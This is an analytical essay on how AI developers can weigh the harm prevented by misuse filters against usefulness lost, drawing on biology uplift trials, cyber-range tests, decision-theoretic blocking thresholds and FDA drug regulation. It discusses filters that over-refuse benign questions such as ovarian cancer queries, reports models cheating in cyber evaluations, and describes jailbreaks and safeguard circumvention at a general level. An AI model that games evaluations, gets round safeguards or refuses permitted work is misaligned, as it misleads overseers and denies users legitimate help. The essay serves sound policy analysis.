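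In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with the internet but no AI provided a comparison on four of the eight problem sets, and the novices with AI did better on three of them. This comparison somewhat favors the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of them.

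A leading model also outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. The experts had internet access and averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. Ho and Berg argue that such tests are more informative when a model does badly. A model that cannot answer the questions probably adds little danger, but one that can may still be of little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

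The largest trial in a real laboratory had a much less alarming result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

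The main measure was whether a participant could grow cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold the equipment.

AI seemed to help people make progress. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered the novices' chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

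The range is so wide because few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 5% to 10% would need about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as this one had.

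The formula also requires the added chance of success, which can't be calculated from a ratio alone. For the three core tasks together, the researchers estimated a ratio of 1.32. Since 6.6% of novices succeeded without AI, that ratio means about two more successes per 100 novices, with a range from two fewer to nine more. But these novices had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would have to get without attracting attention. If that lowered the chance of success without AI to 1 in 10,000, the same ratio would add only about 3 successes per 100,000 attempts.

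A real attacker could also have advantages that these novices lacked, such as more time, a newer model or some training. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with university-level biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists systems that already automate parts of biological design and laboratory work, though none has carried out the whole process of making a weapon. The trials are therefore fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence about a trained biologist with a model from late 2026, who is probably the greater worry.

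### Whether AI can carry out a cyberattack

Cyberattacks don't require a laboratory, so testers can let a model attempt a whole attack. AISI does this on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

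AISI then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy. It had stronger defenses than earlier ranges and, unlike them, no deliberate way in. AISI published the results in December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The times and costs in this table come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

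| OpenAI model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs are unlikely to be luck. A model that solved the range 78% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

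A real company would be harder to attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the simulated network had no security team watching it and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public versions can do. In July, AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so testers have to check how a model reached its goal as well as whether it did.

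Results from tests on real software are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers challenges in which models look for unknown flaws in real products. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult, "elite" challenges.

AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's judgment that both Astra models reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. By OpenAI's definition, a model can reach this level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

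The low cost may matter as much as the success rate. At $168 a run, an attacker could try 1,000 networks for $168,000. If defenses stopped 99% of these attempts, the attacker would still get into ten networks, for $16,800 each. A criminal who once had to choose a few targets could attack many, so an estimate of harm based on the current number of attempts would be too low.

### How much of the harm a restriction stops

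A safeguard may prevent a smaller share of harm than the share of harmful requests it catches, because a blocked attacker can rephrase the request, try again or use another model. If a filter catches 99% of harmful requests and someone makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. In practice, attempts are not independent, and a developer may close the account long before the hundredth.

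Each request is another chance for an attacker to be caught, so attacks that need many different answers are harder. A jailbreak that works on every request removes this difficulty, which is why Anthropic's scale scores jailbreaks higher when they work for many kinds of attack. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates such universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

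In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. This suggests the safeguards of mid-2025 stopped only a small share of such requests. But the questions came from scientific tests and had legitimate uses, so the figure does not apply to openly malicious requests. It also does not apply to Fable, whose filters are much stricter.

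Developers can get a more relevant figure by paying people to break the safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. OpenAI found that most experts in attacking AI models cannot judge whether an answer about biology is dangerous, while most biologists have little experience of getting past safeguards, so it puts them in teams together. The test should also measure what a blocked attacker does next. If he switches to a model that is nearly as good, the restriction has prevented only the extra harm he could have done with the first one.

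### Putting a value on the damage

Some damage already has a price, such as the cost of restoring a company's computers. For deaths, economists use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks of dying. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $120 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $12 million to prevent one expected death, so that is the value of a statistical life. US government agencies use figures above $10 million when they assess safety rules.

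An analyst can then list loss scenarios, estimate how much the restriction lowers the probability of each, and add up the results. The numbers in this table are invented, except for the assumed $12 million per death.

| Scenario | Reduction per year | Damage if it happens | Expected damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary break-ins | 25 fewer | $400,000 each | $10 million |
| Cyberattack on hospitals that kills 20 people | 1 in 10 | $240 million | $24 million |
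| Engineered pandemic that kills 1 million people | 1 in 100,000 | $12 trillion | $120 million |

The pandemic accounts for 78% of the total, even though it would almost certainly not have happened in any given year. That share would rise to 97% if the restriction lowered the pandemic's probability by 1 in 10,000 instead, and fall to 26% if the reduction were 1 in a million. The total therefore depends mostly on a number that nobody can measure, and no trial with a few hundred people could distinguish between these three values.

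When estimates of a risk differ widely, the highest ones largely determine the average. Suppose an analyst thinks that estimates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million are equally likely to be right. The average is about 1 in 20,000, which is half the higher estimate but fifty times the lower one. Even if the analyst gives the higher estimate much less weight, it can still raise the average well above the lower one.

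The value of a statistical life was never meant for disasters on this scale. At $12 million each, the lives of everyone on Earth would come to about $96 quadrillion, which is far more than all the world's wealth and so more than people could pay. The figure also leaves out the collapse of institutions and the loss of future generations. Anthropic describes biological attacks with AI as a low-probability, high-impact risk, and says its staff disagree about how large the risk is and whether anyone can usefully estimate it. The calculation still shows which assumptions most affect the answer. A developer will need some such estimate to set a blocking threshold, the probability of harm above which blocking a request does more good than answering it.

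### Why a lack of attacks is hard to interpret

If few people have used AI to cause serious harm, that could mean that the safeguards are working, that hardly anyone has tried, or that the models are too weak to help those who do. Similarly, few deaths among patients on clozapine could mean that the required blood tests worked or that the danger was smaller than doctors feared.

A short record is also weak evidence about rare events. If attacks happened at random at an average rate of one a year, the chance of seeing none in three years would still be 5%. Three years without an attack can therefore rule out a rate much above one a year, but not a rate of one a decade, which could still be disastrous if an attack caused a pandemic.

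Researchers can test some of the explanations separately. Trials with the safeguards off show whether the models are too weak. The December results make weakness a much less convincing explanation for hacking than it was in the spring, but it still fits the 2025 data on beginners in a laboratory. Red-teaming shows whether the safeguards work. Open-weight models provide evidence about attackers, because users can remove their safeguards. If a capable open-weight model has been available for a year and nobody has used it in an attack, attackers are probably few or face some other obstacle.

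METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment, the danger that a model itself acts against its developer's intentions. That part does not cover misuse by users. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. In their October review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

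METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says that the company redacted nothing and that the review's conclusions did not change during the publication process.

How long a risk stays low depends on why it is low. If good safeguards are responsible, the developer can release a somewhat stronger model with the same safeguards and expect a similar result. If the models are too weak to do harm, that protection disappears as they improve, and the past record can't be used to predict the change. Jurkovic and colleagues did not assess filters on biology or hacking, so their conclusion does not apply directly to misuse. But a developer that cites a lack of attacks as proof that its filters work faces the same objection, because its models may have been too weak to help attackers.

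### Acting on weak evidence

Developers have mostly added safeguards without waiting for better evidence. Anthropic added stricter biology safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make biological weapons. That June, OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments rested on assumptions that are hard to test, but considered it unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be.

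The main argument for this approach is that an unnecessary restriction is easier to reverse than the harm from a missing one. A developer can loosen a filter within weeks, as Anthropic did with Fable, but nobody can recall a virus once it has spread. Good evidence also arrives late, so a developer that waited for proof would be making decisions about models it no longer sold. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and by the end of that year the models they had tested were far behind the best ones. In AISI's hacking tests, it took less than eight months to go from a model that sometimes beat a weak network to models that always beat a strong one.

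Critics can reply that no model could ever meet the standard implied by "we cannot rule it out." A trial may miss uplift because it is too small, or find it only because the test was too easy. Ho and Berg discuss skeptics' objections that written tests miss the manual skills a weapon-maker needs and that suitable laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. If these obstacles are large enough, a filter on biology questions prevents very little harm.

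The argument from rare catastrophes can also support fewer restrictions, so an analyst who counts tiny probabilities of disaster has to count them on both sides. A filter that slows work on vaccines or outbreak detection could make a natural pandemic worse. Under the table's assumptions, a filter that raised the chance of a million deaths from natural disease by 1 in 100,000 a year would cancel its entire benefit against an engineered pandemic.

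Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations available in 2025 were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic's precautions were largely justified anyway. Acting without strong evidence seems reasonable for a narrow filter on the most dangerous biology, where the possible damage is enormous and few people lose anything. It is much harder to justify for a filter that blocks questions about ovarian cancer, because many people lose useful answers that would hardly help an attacker.

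Precaution is also easier to defend if the developer keeps looking for better evidence. Ho and Berg suggest that companies could run detailed laboratory trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, rather than for every new model. A company could announce beforehand what result would lead it to loosen or tighten its filter, much as Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before their trial began. That would make it harder for the company to dismiss a reassuring result as a flaw in the trial while accepting an alarming one as proof.

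## Deciding when the harm prevented justifies the usefulness lost

A developer has to set its filter before it has good evidence, because a model in use must either answer or block each request. The developer can set it using a rule from decision theory, with whatever estimates are available of how likely a request is to be harmful and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### The blocking threshold

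Call the probability that a request is harmful p. Blocking a benign request costs b, answering a harmful one costs h, and correct decisions cost nothing. The average cost of each choice is then:

- blocking: (1 − p) × b
- answering: p × h

Blocking is better when p × h is greater than (1 − p) × b. Adding p × b to both sides gives p × (b + h) > b, and dividing by b + h gives the rule:

block when p > b / (b + h)

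Suppose a needless block costs a user $2, and answering an attacker's request raises the chance of a $20 billion disaster by one in a million. Then the expected harm h is $20,000, and the blocking threshold is 2/20,002, or about 1 in 10,000. The developer should block a request that is 99.9% likely to be harmless, because the 0.1% chance that it comes from an attacker is ten times the threshold.

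Banks follow the same rule, though it may seem harsh. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general form of it and points out that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives a version for doctors. A doctor who cannot test any further should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who is sick and H is the net harm of treating someone who is not. If blocking takes the place of treatment, the two formulas are identical.

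Some harm can remain even when a decision is correct. In a worked example from *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, a missed disease does 95 units of harm, a disease that doctors find and treat does 15, and an unnecessary intervention does 5. Finding the disease therefore prevents 80 units of harm, not 95, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. Likewise, h should count only marginal harm, not all the harm an attacker does.

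Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the cost. In the example above, p is the chance that the sender is an attacker, and the $20,000 already accounts for most attackers failing. If p were instead the chance that the request leads to a disaster, h would have to be the full $20 billion. An analyst who combined that much smaller p with the $20,000 would count the attacker's low chance of success twice and block far too few requests.

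A classifier's score may also differ from p, because developers often train classifiers on a much higher proportion of harmful examples than real users send. Elkan gives a correction. If half the training examples were harmful, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a request is harmful. If only 1 in 10,000 real requests is harmful, the same score means odds of 9 to 9,999, so p is about 0.09%.

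Many safeguard classifiers nevertheless use a default cutoff of 0.5. If the score were a true probability, that cutoff would make sense only when b equals h, meaning that refusing to help with homework is as bad as helping an attacker. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test in Southeast Asian languages, found that two such classifiers did best at a cutoff of about 0.1. Its measure of "best" balances missed harm against false alarms but doesn't account for how bad each one is, so 0.1 may not be right for a particular developer.

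The same reasoning applies to a change in a whole filter. A stricter filter blocks more requests of both kinds, and it pays only if

h / b > (benign requests / harmful requests) × (extra share of benign blocked / extra share of harmful blocked)

*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that attaching an image to a borderline question made one model refuse 51 percentage points more of the benign questions and 18 points more of the harmful ones. The paper estimates that if 10% of requests were harmful, a harmful answer would have to be about 25 times as bad as a needless refusal to justify the extra refusals. Blunt safeguards are harder to justify when misuse is rarer. In this case, the ratio rises to about 280 if 1% of requests are harmful and about 2,800 if 0.1% are.

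### Fallbacks and substitutes

A fallback lowers b, the value lost per block. If a blocked user gets an answer from Opus worth $1.80 instead of one from Fable worth $2, the block loses 20 cents of value, and the threshold in the example falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. A developer with a good fallback can therefore justify a stricter filter than a developer whose system refuses blocked requests outright.

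Freely available substitutes lower h, which raises the threshold and weakens the case for blocking. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested weaker models on the same tasks. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5. Fable's answer therefore added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do.

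Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and accepted that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The damage from those answers could hardly justify the extra flags. But the Amazon report had led to the export controls that made Anthropic withdraw both Fable and Mythos, so answering also risked the loss of the whole product. A developer's own h can therefore be much larger than society's, and its filter will then be stricter than society would want.

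Substitutes also help blocked users, so they lower b too. If a rival model halves both b and h, the threshold doesn't change. It rises only if the rival replaces a larger share of the attacker's gain than of the ordinary user's. This may be true of open-weight models, since an attacker has more reason than a patient to make the effort to set one up.

### Why Anthropic blocks requests that are probably benign

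Anthropic's safety margin amounts to a deliberately low blocking threshold. The company said it blocked almost all biology at Fable 5's launch because misuse in that field could be catastrophic. In the formula, that means h is far larger than b.

The filter blocked questions about ovarian cancer because its threshold was low and its classifier was crude. Suppose the classifier can tell only that a question is about biology, and that 1 in 5,000 biology questions is harmful. If the filter blocks any question with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, it has to block them all. A better classifier might put that chance at 1 in 10 million for the cancer question and 1 in 50 for a question about growing a virus. With the same threshold, the filter would then block only the virus question. Anthropic attributes the narrower filter of August 2026 to a classifier that is better at telling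 benign from dual-use questions. The change therefore need not mean that Anthropic had become more willing to take risks.

It said it launched with the crude version because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Suppose people outside biology gain $50 million a week from Fable. An eight-week delay would cost them $400 million, and biologists would gain nothing in the meantime.

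The argument holds only until a better filter could be built. After that, the fair comparison is between the crude filter and the better one, and the loss to biologists counts in full. Anthropic announced the narrower filter 59 days after the launch, which is consistent with its estimate of the delay. The argument also assumes the company had only two options, but it could have launched with a somewhat smaller margin, though that would have meant trusting a classifier it did not yet consider precise enough.

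The simple formula leaves out a second purpose of the margin, which is to guard against attackers who reword requests to look safer. A trick that slightly lowers the classifier's score lets through only the requests just above the cutoff. With a wide margin, these are mostly harmless, and an attacker needs a much better trick to get anything dangerous through. Anthropic classed the jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor ones of this kind. A developer therefore has reason to set the cutoff lower when people are trying to fool the classifier than it would for the same scores from honest users.

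### Break-even analysis

The threshold requires an estimate of h, which may be little better than a guess. An analyst can instead work out how much harm a restriction would have to prevent to justify the usefulness lost. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) describes this as standard practice in the US government when agencies cannot put a number on a rule's benefits. From 2009 to 2012, Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews regulations.

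For an AI filter, the break-even reduction is the smallest fall in the probability of a given harm that would justify the filter's cost:

break-even reduction = yearly cost of the restriction / damage if the harm happens

Suppose a filter blocks 100 million benign requests a year at a cost of $2 each, or $200 million. If it is meant to prevent a $20 billion disaster, it breaks even when it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by one percentage point. The filter is worth having if it cuts that chance from, say, 3% to less than 2%.

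Now suppose the developer improves the filter so that it blocks 85% fewer benign requests. The cost falls to $30 million and the break-even risk reduction to 0.15 points, provided the filter still catches the harmful requests. Anthropic says it verified that its August classifier still "generally" responds to harmful and dual-use research content, but its announcement gives no catch rate for either version. The missing rate matters less here because saving $170 million would justify some loss of protection. In this example, the developer should prefer the new filter unless its risk reduction is at least 0.85 points smaller than the old one's.

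The US government has used this kind of calculation for terrorism. In *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, LaTourrette and Willis (2007) applied it to a proposed rule on the documents people must show at US land borders. They used an insurance industry model that combines thousands of possible attacks, each weighted by its probability, and put the expected loss from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year. The rule would have to reduce that loss by 7% to 13% to pay for itself. If the true risk were half as large, the required reduction would double to between 14% and 26%.

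Combining many kinds of attack has an advantage over asking whether a rule would stop one particular plot, because terrorists may respond to the rule by choosing another target. Similarly, an attacker blocked by a filter may switch to another model. But LaTourrette and Willis caution that a break-even figure shows only what a rule needs to achieve. A 7% target is not evidence that checking documents reduces terrorism by 7%.

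Sunstein suggests ways to make the comparison less arbitrary. Sometimes an agency can set a lower or upper bound on the benefits. If even the most skeptical credible expert thinks the illustrative filter prevents two points of risk, or even the most worried one thinks it prevents only a tenth of a point, the developer can stop arguing about the exact number. An agency can also compare the benefit with something that already has a price, such as the value of a statistical life. If it can do neither, it should name the missing information and state the conditions that would justify the rule. A developer that did this would at least give outsiders a specific claim to dispute.

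### A separate sum for each kind of request

A filter can pass a break-even test as a whole even if most of its blocks lose more in usefulness than they prevent in harm. Anthropic's August announcement distinguishes among everyday and educational questions, clinical work, and professional research in fields such as virology. The table splits the illustrative $200 million among these groups. All its numbers are invented.

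| Requests | Benign blocks a year | Cost per block | Total cost | Break-even reduction | Actual reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School biology and everyday health | 80 million | $0.50 | $40 million | 0.20 points | 0.01 points |
| Clinical work | 19 million | $4 | $76 million | 0.38 points | 0.09 points |
| Professional research | 1 million | $84 | $84 million | 0.42 points | 1.10 points |
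| All | 100 million | $2 | $200 million | 1.00 point | 1.20 points |

The whole filter prevents $240 million of expected damage at a cost of $200 million, so it is worth having. But blocking research questions accounts for $220 million of the prevented damage and costs $84 million. If the developer stopped blocking the other two groups, the net gain would rise from $40 million to $136 million, though researchers would still lose the most per request.

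An attacker can present a research-level biology question as homework, so allowing school-level questions could make the research filter easier to evade. If it did, the developer would have to subtract the lost protection from the gain in usefulness. The developer could measure that loss by having red-teamers try to get research-level answers through school-level questions.

### A medical calculation

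The closest medical parallel is a calculation of how strict the FDA should be about evidence that a drug works, in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019). Approving an ineffective drug is a Type I error, and rejecting an effective one is a Type II error. By convention, trial designers limit the chance that an ineffective drug passes to 2.5%, whatever the disease. They make the trial large enough to give an effective drug a good chance of passing, often 80%.

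The researchers instead chose the trial size and pass mark that together minimized expected harm to patients. A working paper with the same title by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) sets out the steps. They measured the harm per patient of rejecting an effective drug by the severity of the disease, which they scored from US data on deaths and disability on a scale from 0 (perfect health) to 1 (death). They measured the harm of approving an ineffective drug by the average harm from medical treatment, which came to 0.07 on the same scale. They assumed that half of the drugs in trials work. They also counted harm during the trial, because patients may be taking a useless drug and every extra participant delays an effective drug for everyone else.

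With these values, the FDA should approve a drug under the threshold formula if its probability of working is above 0.07 / (0.07 + severity). The last column of the table shows this threshold for the severities in the working paper.

| Disease | Severity | Optimal Type I error rate | Approve if the chance that it works exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 13% |
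| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 37% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 58% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 58% |

The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By this calculation, the usual 2.5% is much too strict for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer, which most patients survive.

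The 27.9% error rate is the chance that an ineffective drug would be approved. An effective drug would be approved almost 99% of the time, so if half the candidates work, about 22% of the approved drugs would be ineffective, not 27.9%.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If 60% of candidate drugs for pancreatic cancer worked instead of 50%, the optimal error rate would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. The study also assigns the same harm, 0.07, to every ineffective drug, although a toxic cancer drug probably does more harm than the average treatment. Montazerhodjat and Lo proposed that a board of patients, doctors and others advise the FDA on the harms, and surveys of patients' preferences could also provide estimates. The convention has become a little less rigid. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the FDA's new draft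 guidance allows some trials to justify their design without the usual error rate, if the agency agrees.

FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) uses the working paper to argue that the FDA is far too cautious because it is blamed for approving bad drugs but not for the "invisible graveyard" of people who die for lack of good ones. An AI company has a similar incentive. If its model helps someone carry out an attack, journalists will name the company, but they can't identify a patient who died because a biologist got a weaker answer. FEE's argument fits the results for pancreatic cancer better than those for prostate cancer, where the usual standard was not strict enough.

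The method applies to AI better than the numbers do, because a dying patient can accept a drug's risk to himself, while the possible victims of an engineered virus have not agreed to the risk they face.

### Objections to weighing costs against benefits

All these calculations assume someone can estimate the probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (2025) contrasts AI with medicines, where regulators mostly know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and need to find out how often they occur. With advanced AI, some of the important events may be ones that nobody has imagined, so an analyst cannot assign them probabilities.

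The US government has accepted a version of this objection for terrorism. The Center for Progressive Reform noted that the White House left almost all homeland security rules out of its yearly totals of regulatory costs and benefits, because any judgment about a hypothetical attack would be conjecture. But money spent on preventing an unlikely attack can't be spent on a common disease. The Cato Institute has argued that officials should treat terrorism like other hazards to life, and that failing to do so "is irresponsible and costs lives".

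Break-even analysis partly answers the objection because it doesn't need a starting probability. Someone still has to judge whether one percentage point is plausible, but people can often do that even when they couldn't produce their own estimate. Break-even analysis can't help with disasters nobody has thought of. The possibility of such disasters is a reason to keep some extra caution for new abilities, but it doesn't help decide which requests to block.

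Another difficulty is that the worst losses may have no limit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. If h is infinite, the blocking threshold is zero and the developer should block everything. A very large finite h has nearly the same effect. If each person's life is worth $12 million, human extinction would do $96 quadrillion in damage, and a $200 million filter would break even if it reduced the chance of extinction by 1 in 480 million. No one could show whether a filter reduces the risk by that much.

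Blocking vaccine research could also contribute to a catastrophe, so the calculation depends on the difference between two tiny, unknown probabilities. It is more useful to repeat the calculation for a range of disasters of limited size and see whether the decision changes. If a filter on school biology isn't justified when the assumed damage is $20 billion or $2 trillion, an analyst needs a good reason to accept it at $96 quadrillion.

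A restriction can also burden some people and benefit others. A filter that costs $2 on each of 100 million requests and one that costs 10,000 scientists $20,000 each both cost $200 million, but the second could end careers. *The Uncontrolled Variable* found that the extra refusals in its tests were of benign questions about subjects such as self-harm and privacy. People who ask such questions may particularly need an answer. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), which concerns safeguards against AI misuse in academic publishing, says that sophisticated people may learn to get around a control while its mistakes continue to affect ordinary users. That would reduce the benefit over time without reducing the usefulness lost.

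Sunstein accepts that how gains and losses are distributed can matter enough to override the totals. He discusses a rule that gives people in wheelchairs access to public bathrooms. If they would pay $200 a year for it, that figure may reflect how much money they have more than how much the access improves their lives. A government might want to provide the access even if others lost more than wheelchair users gained. An analyst can give extra weight to such groups or report their losses separately. For AI filters, separate reporting is easier to defend because it avoids adding disputes over the weights.

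Some people object to putting a price on certain harms, perhaps because they think no sum of money is equivalent to a human life or a person's dignity. Sunstein agrees that these goods differ in kind from money, but replies that every decision sets a limit on what people will give up for them, whether or not anyone states it. A developer that allows questions about growing bacteria has accepted some risk to life in exchange for better science lessons. Stating the limit makes the choice easier to check and to compare with others.

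That reply works for choices between risks that everyone shares. It is less convincing when one group gains and another group may die, because showing that the first gains more than the second loses does not show that the second has to accept the risk. This is probably the best reason for adding limits that do not depend on the total.

### Rival rules

The precautionary principle favors acting against a possible catastrophe before anyone has shown it is likely. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) defends applying it to AI. The paper quotes a critic, McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case" against current regulation of existential risks from AI because regulation would delay benefits. But it points out that Sunstein, whose work critics of precaution often cite, accepts "a large margin of safety" where a risk is catastrophic and nobody can determine its probability.

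Critics of precaution can object that a rule against taking any unproven risk would forbid both releasing a biology model and withholding one that might find a cure. Supporters therefore need to say which catastrophes the rule covers and how much evidence should trigger it.

A fixed risk ceiling sets in advance the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. Aviation has such a ceiling. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that a ceiling would make it harder for an AI company to see a risk estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. It could also make companies treat different dangers consistently.

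There are two objections to risk ceilings: AI risks are extremely hard to estimate, and a ceiling gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* accepts both objections and recommends that, for now, ceilings inform decisions but not determine them. Ceilings could help set capability thresholds, which are the levels of dangerous skill at which a company must add safeguards.

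A ceiling also doesn't depend on the cost of reducing risk. Suppose the limit for the $20 billion disaster is 1% a year. A developer at 1.1% would have to buy a filter that brings the risk down to 0.9%, even if it cost $5 billion and prevented only $40 million of expected damage. A developer already at 0.9% would not have to spend $1 million to get down to 0.5%, even though that would prevent $80 million of expected damage.

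British safety law deals with the second problem by requiring companies to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Many industries also set a ceiling on risk, above which the activity may not go ahead. Below it, the company must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If that meant three times the benefit, the company would have to add the illustrative $200 million filter even if it cut the chance of disaster by only a third of a percentage point, instead of a full point. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* recommends ALARP as a way around infinite severity, since the company asks what is practicable instead of multiplying by infinity. But the company still has to judge what a safeguard is worth, and critics say ALARP is vague and encourages excessive caution.

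Most AI companies have not stated how much risk they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The developer promised to keep risks at an "acceptable" level but did not define the "severe harm" it would not tolerate. As the evaluation points out, a company that releases models already accepts some level of risk in practice, so it could at least publish that level.

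Cost-effectiveness analysis avoids the hardest estimates. The developer first decides how much protection it wants, then looks for the way to provide it that loses the least usefulness. If two filters catch the same harmful requests, but one blocks 15 million benign requests and the other blocks 100 million, the first is better however much harm a pandemic would do. This is the easiest way to defend Anthropic's August update, if the new filter catches as much as the old one.

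The method cannot determine how much protection is enough. A developer still needs either a ceiling on risk or a judgment about whether the harm prevented justifies the usefulness lost. A reasonable combination would be a published ceiling on the risk of the very worst outcomes, the filter that meets it with the least loss of usefulness, and a separate break-even figure for each kind of request that the filter still blocks.

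## Restricted drugs: the legal limit on burden, and the clozapine case

Since 2007, US law has required the FDA to keep the burden of its drug restrictions in proportion to the risks they reduce. The FDA has imposed, revised and removed many restrictions under this law, and its decisions are a record of how such a rule works in practice. The schizophrenia drug clozapine is especially useful to study because the United States restricted it for more than 35 years and then stopped, and researchers have begun to measure the result.

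### When the FDA may restrict a drug

Section 355-1 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* (REMS), lets the FDA require a REMS when a drug's benefits would not outweigh its risks without one. Before approving a drug, the FDA has to consider how many people are likely to take it and for how long, how serious their disease is, how much the drug should help, how serious its side effects are, and whether it is a new kind of molecule. It also has to consider how often the same problems occur in these patients without the drug, for the same reason that an estimate of marginal harm leaves out attacks that would succeed without AI. Once a drug is on the market, the FDA can add a REMS only if it learns something new about the drug's safety.

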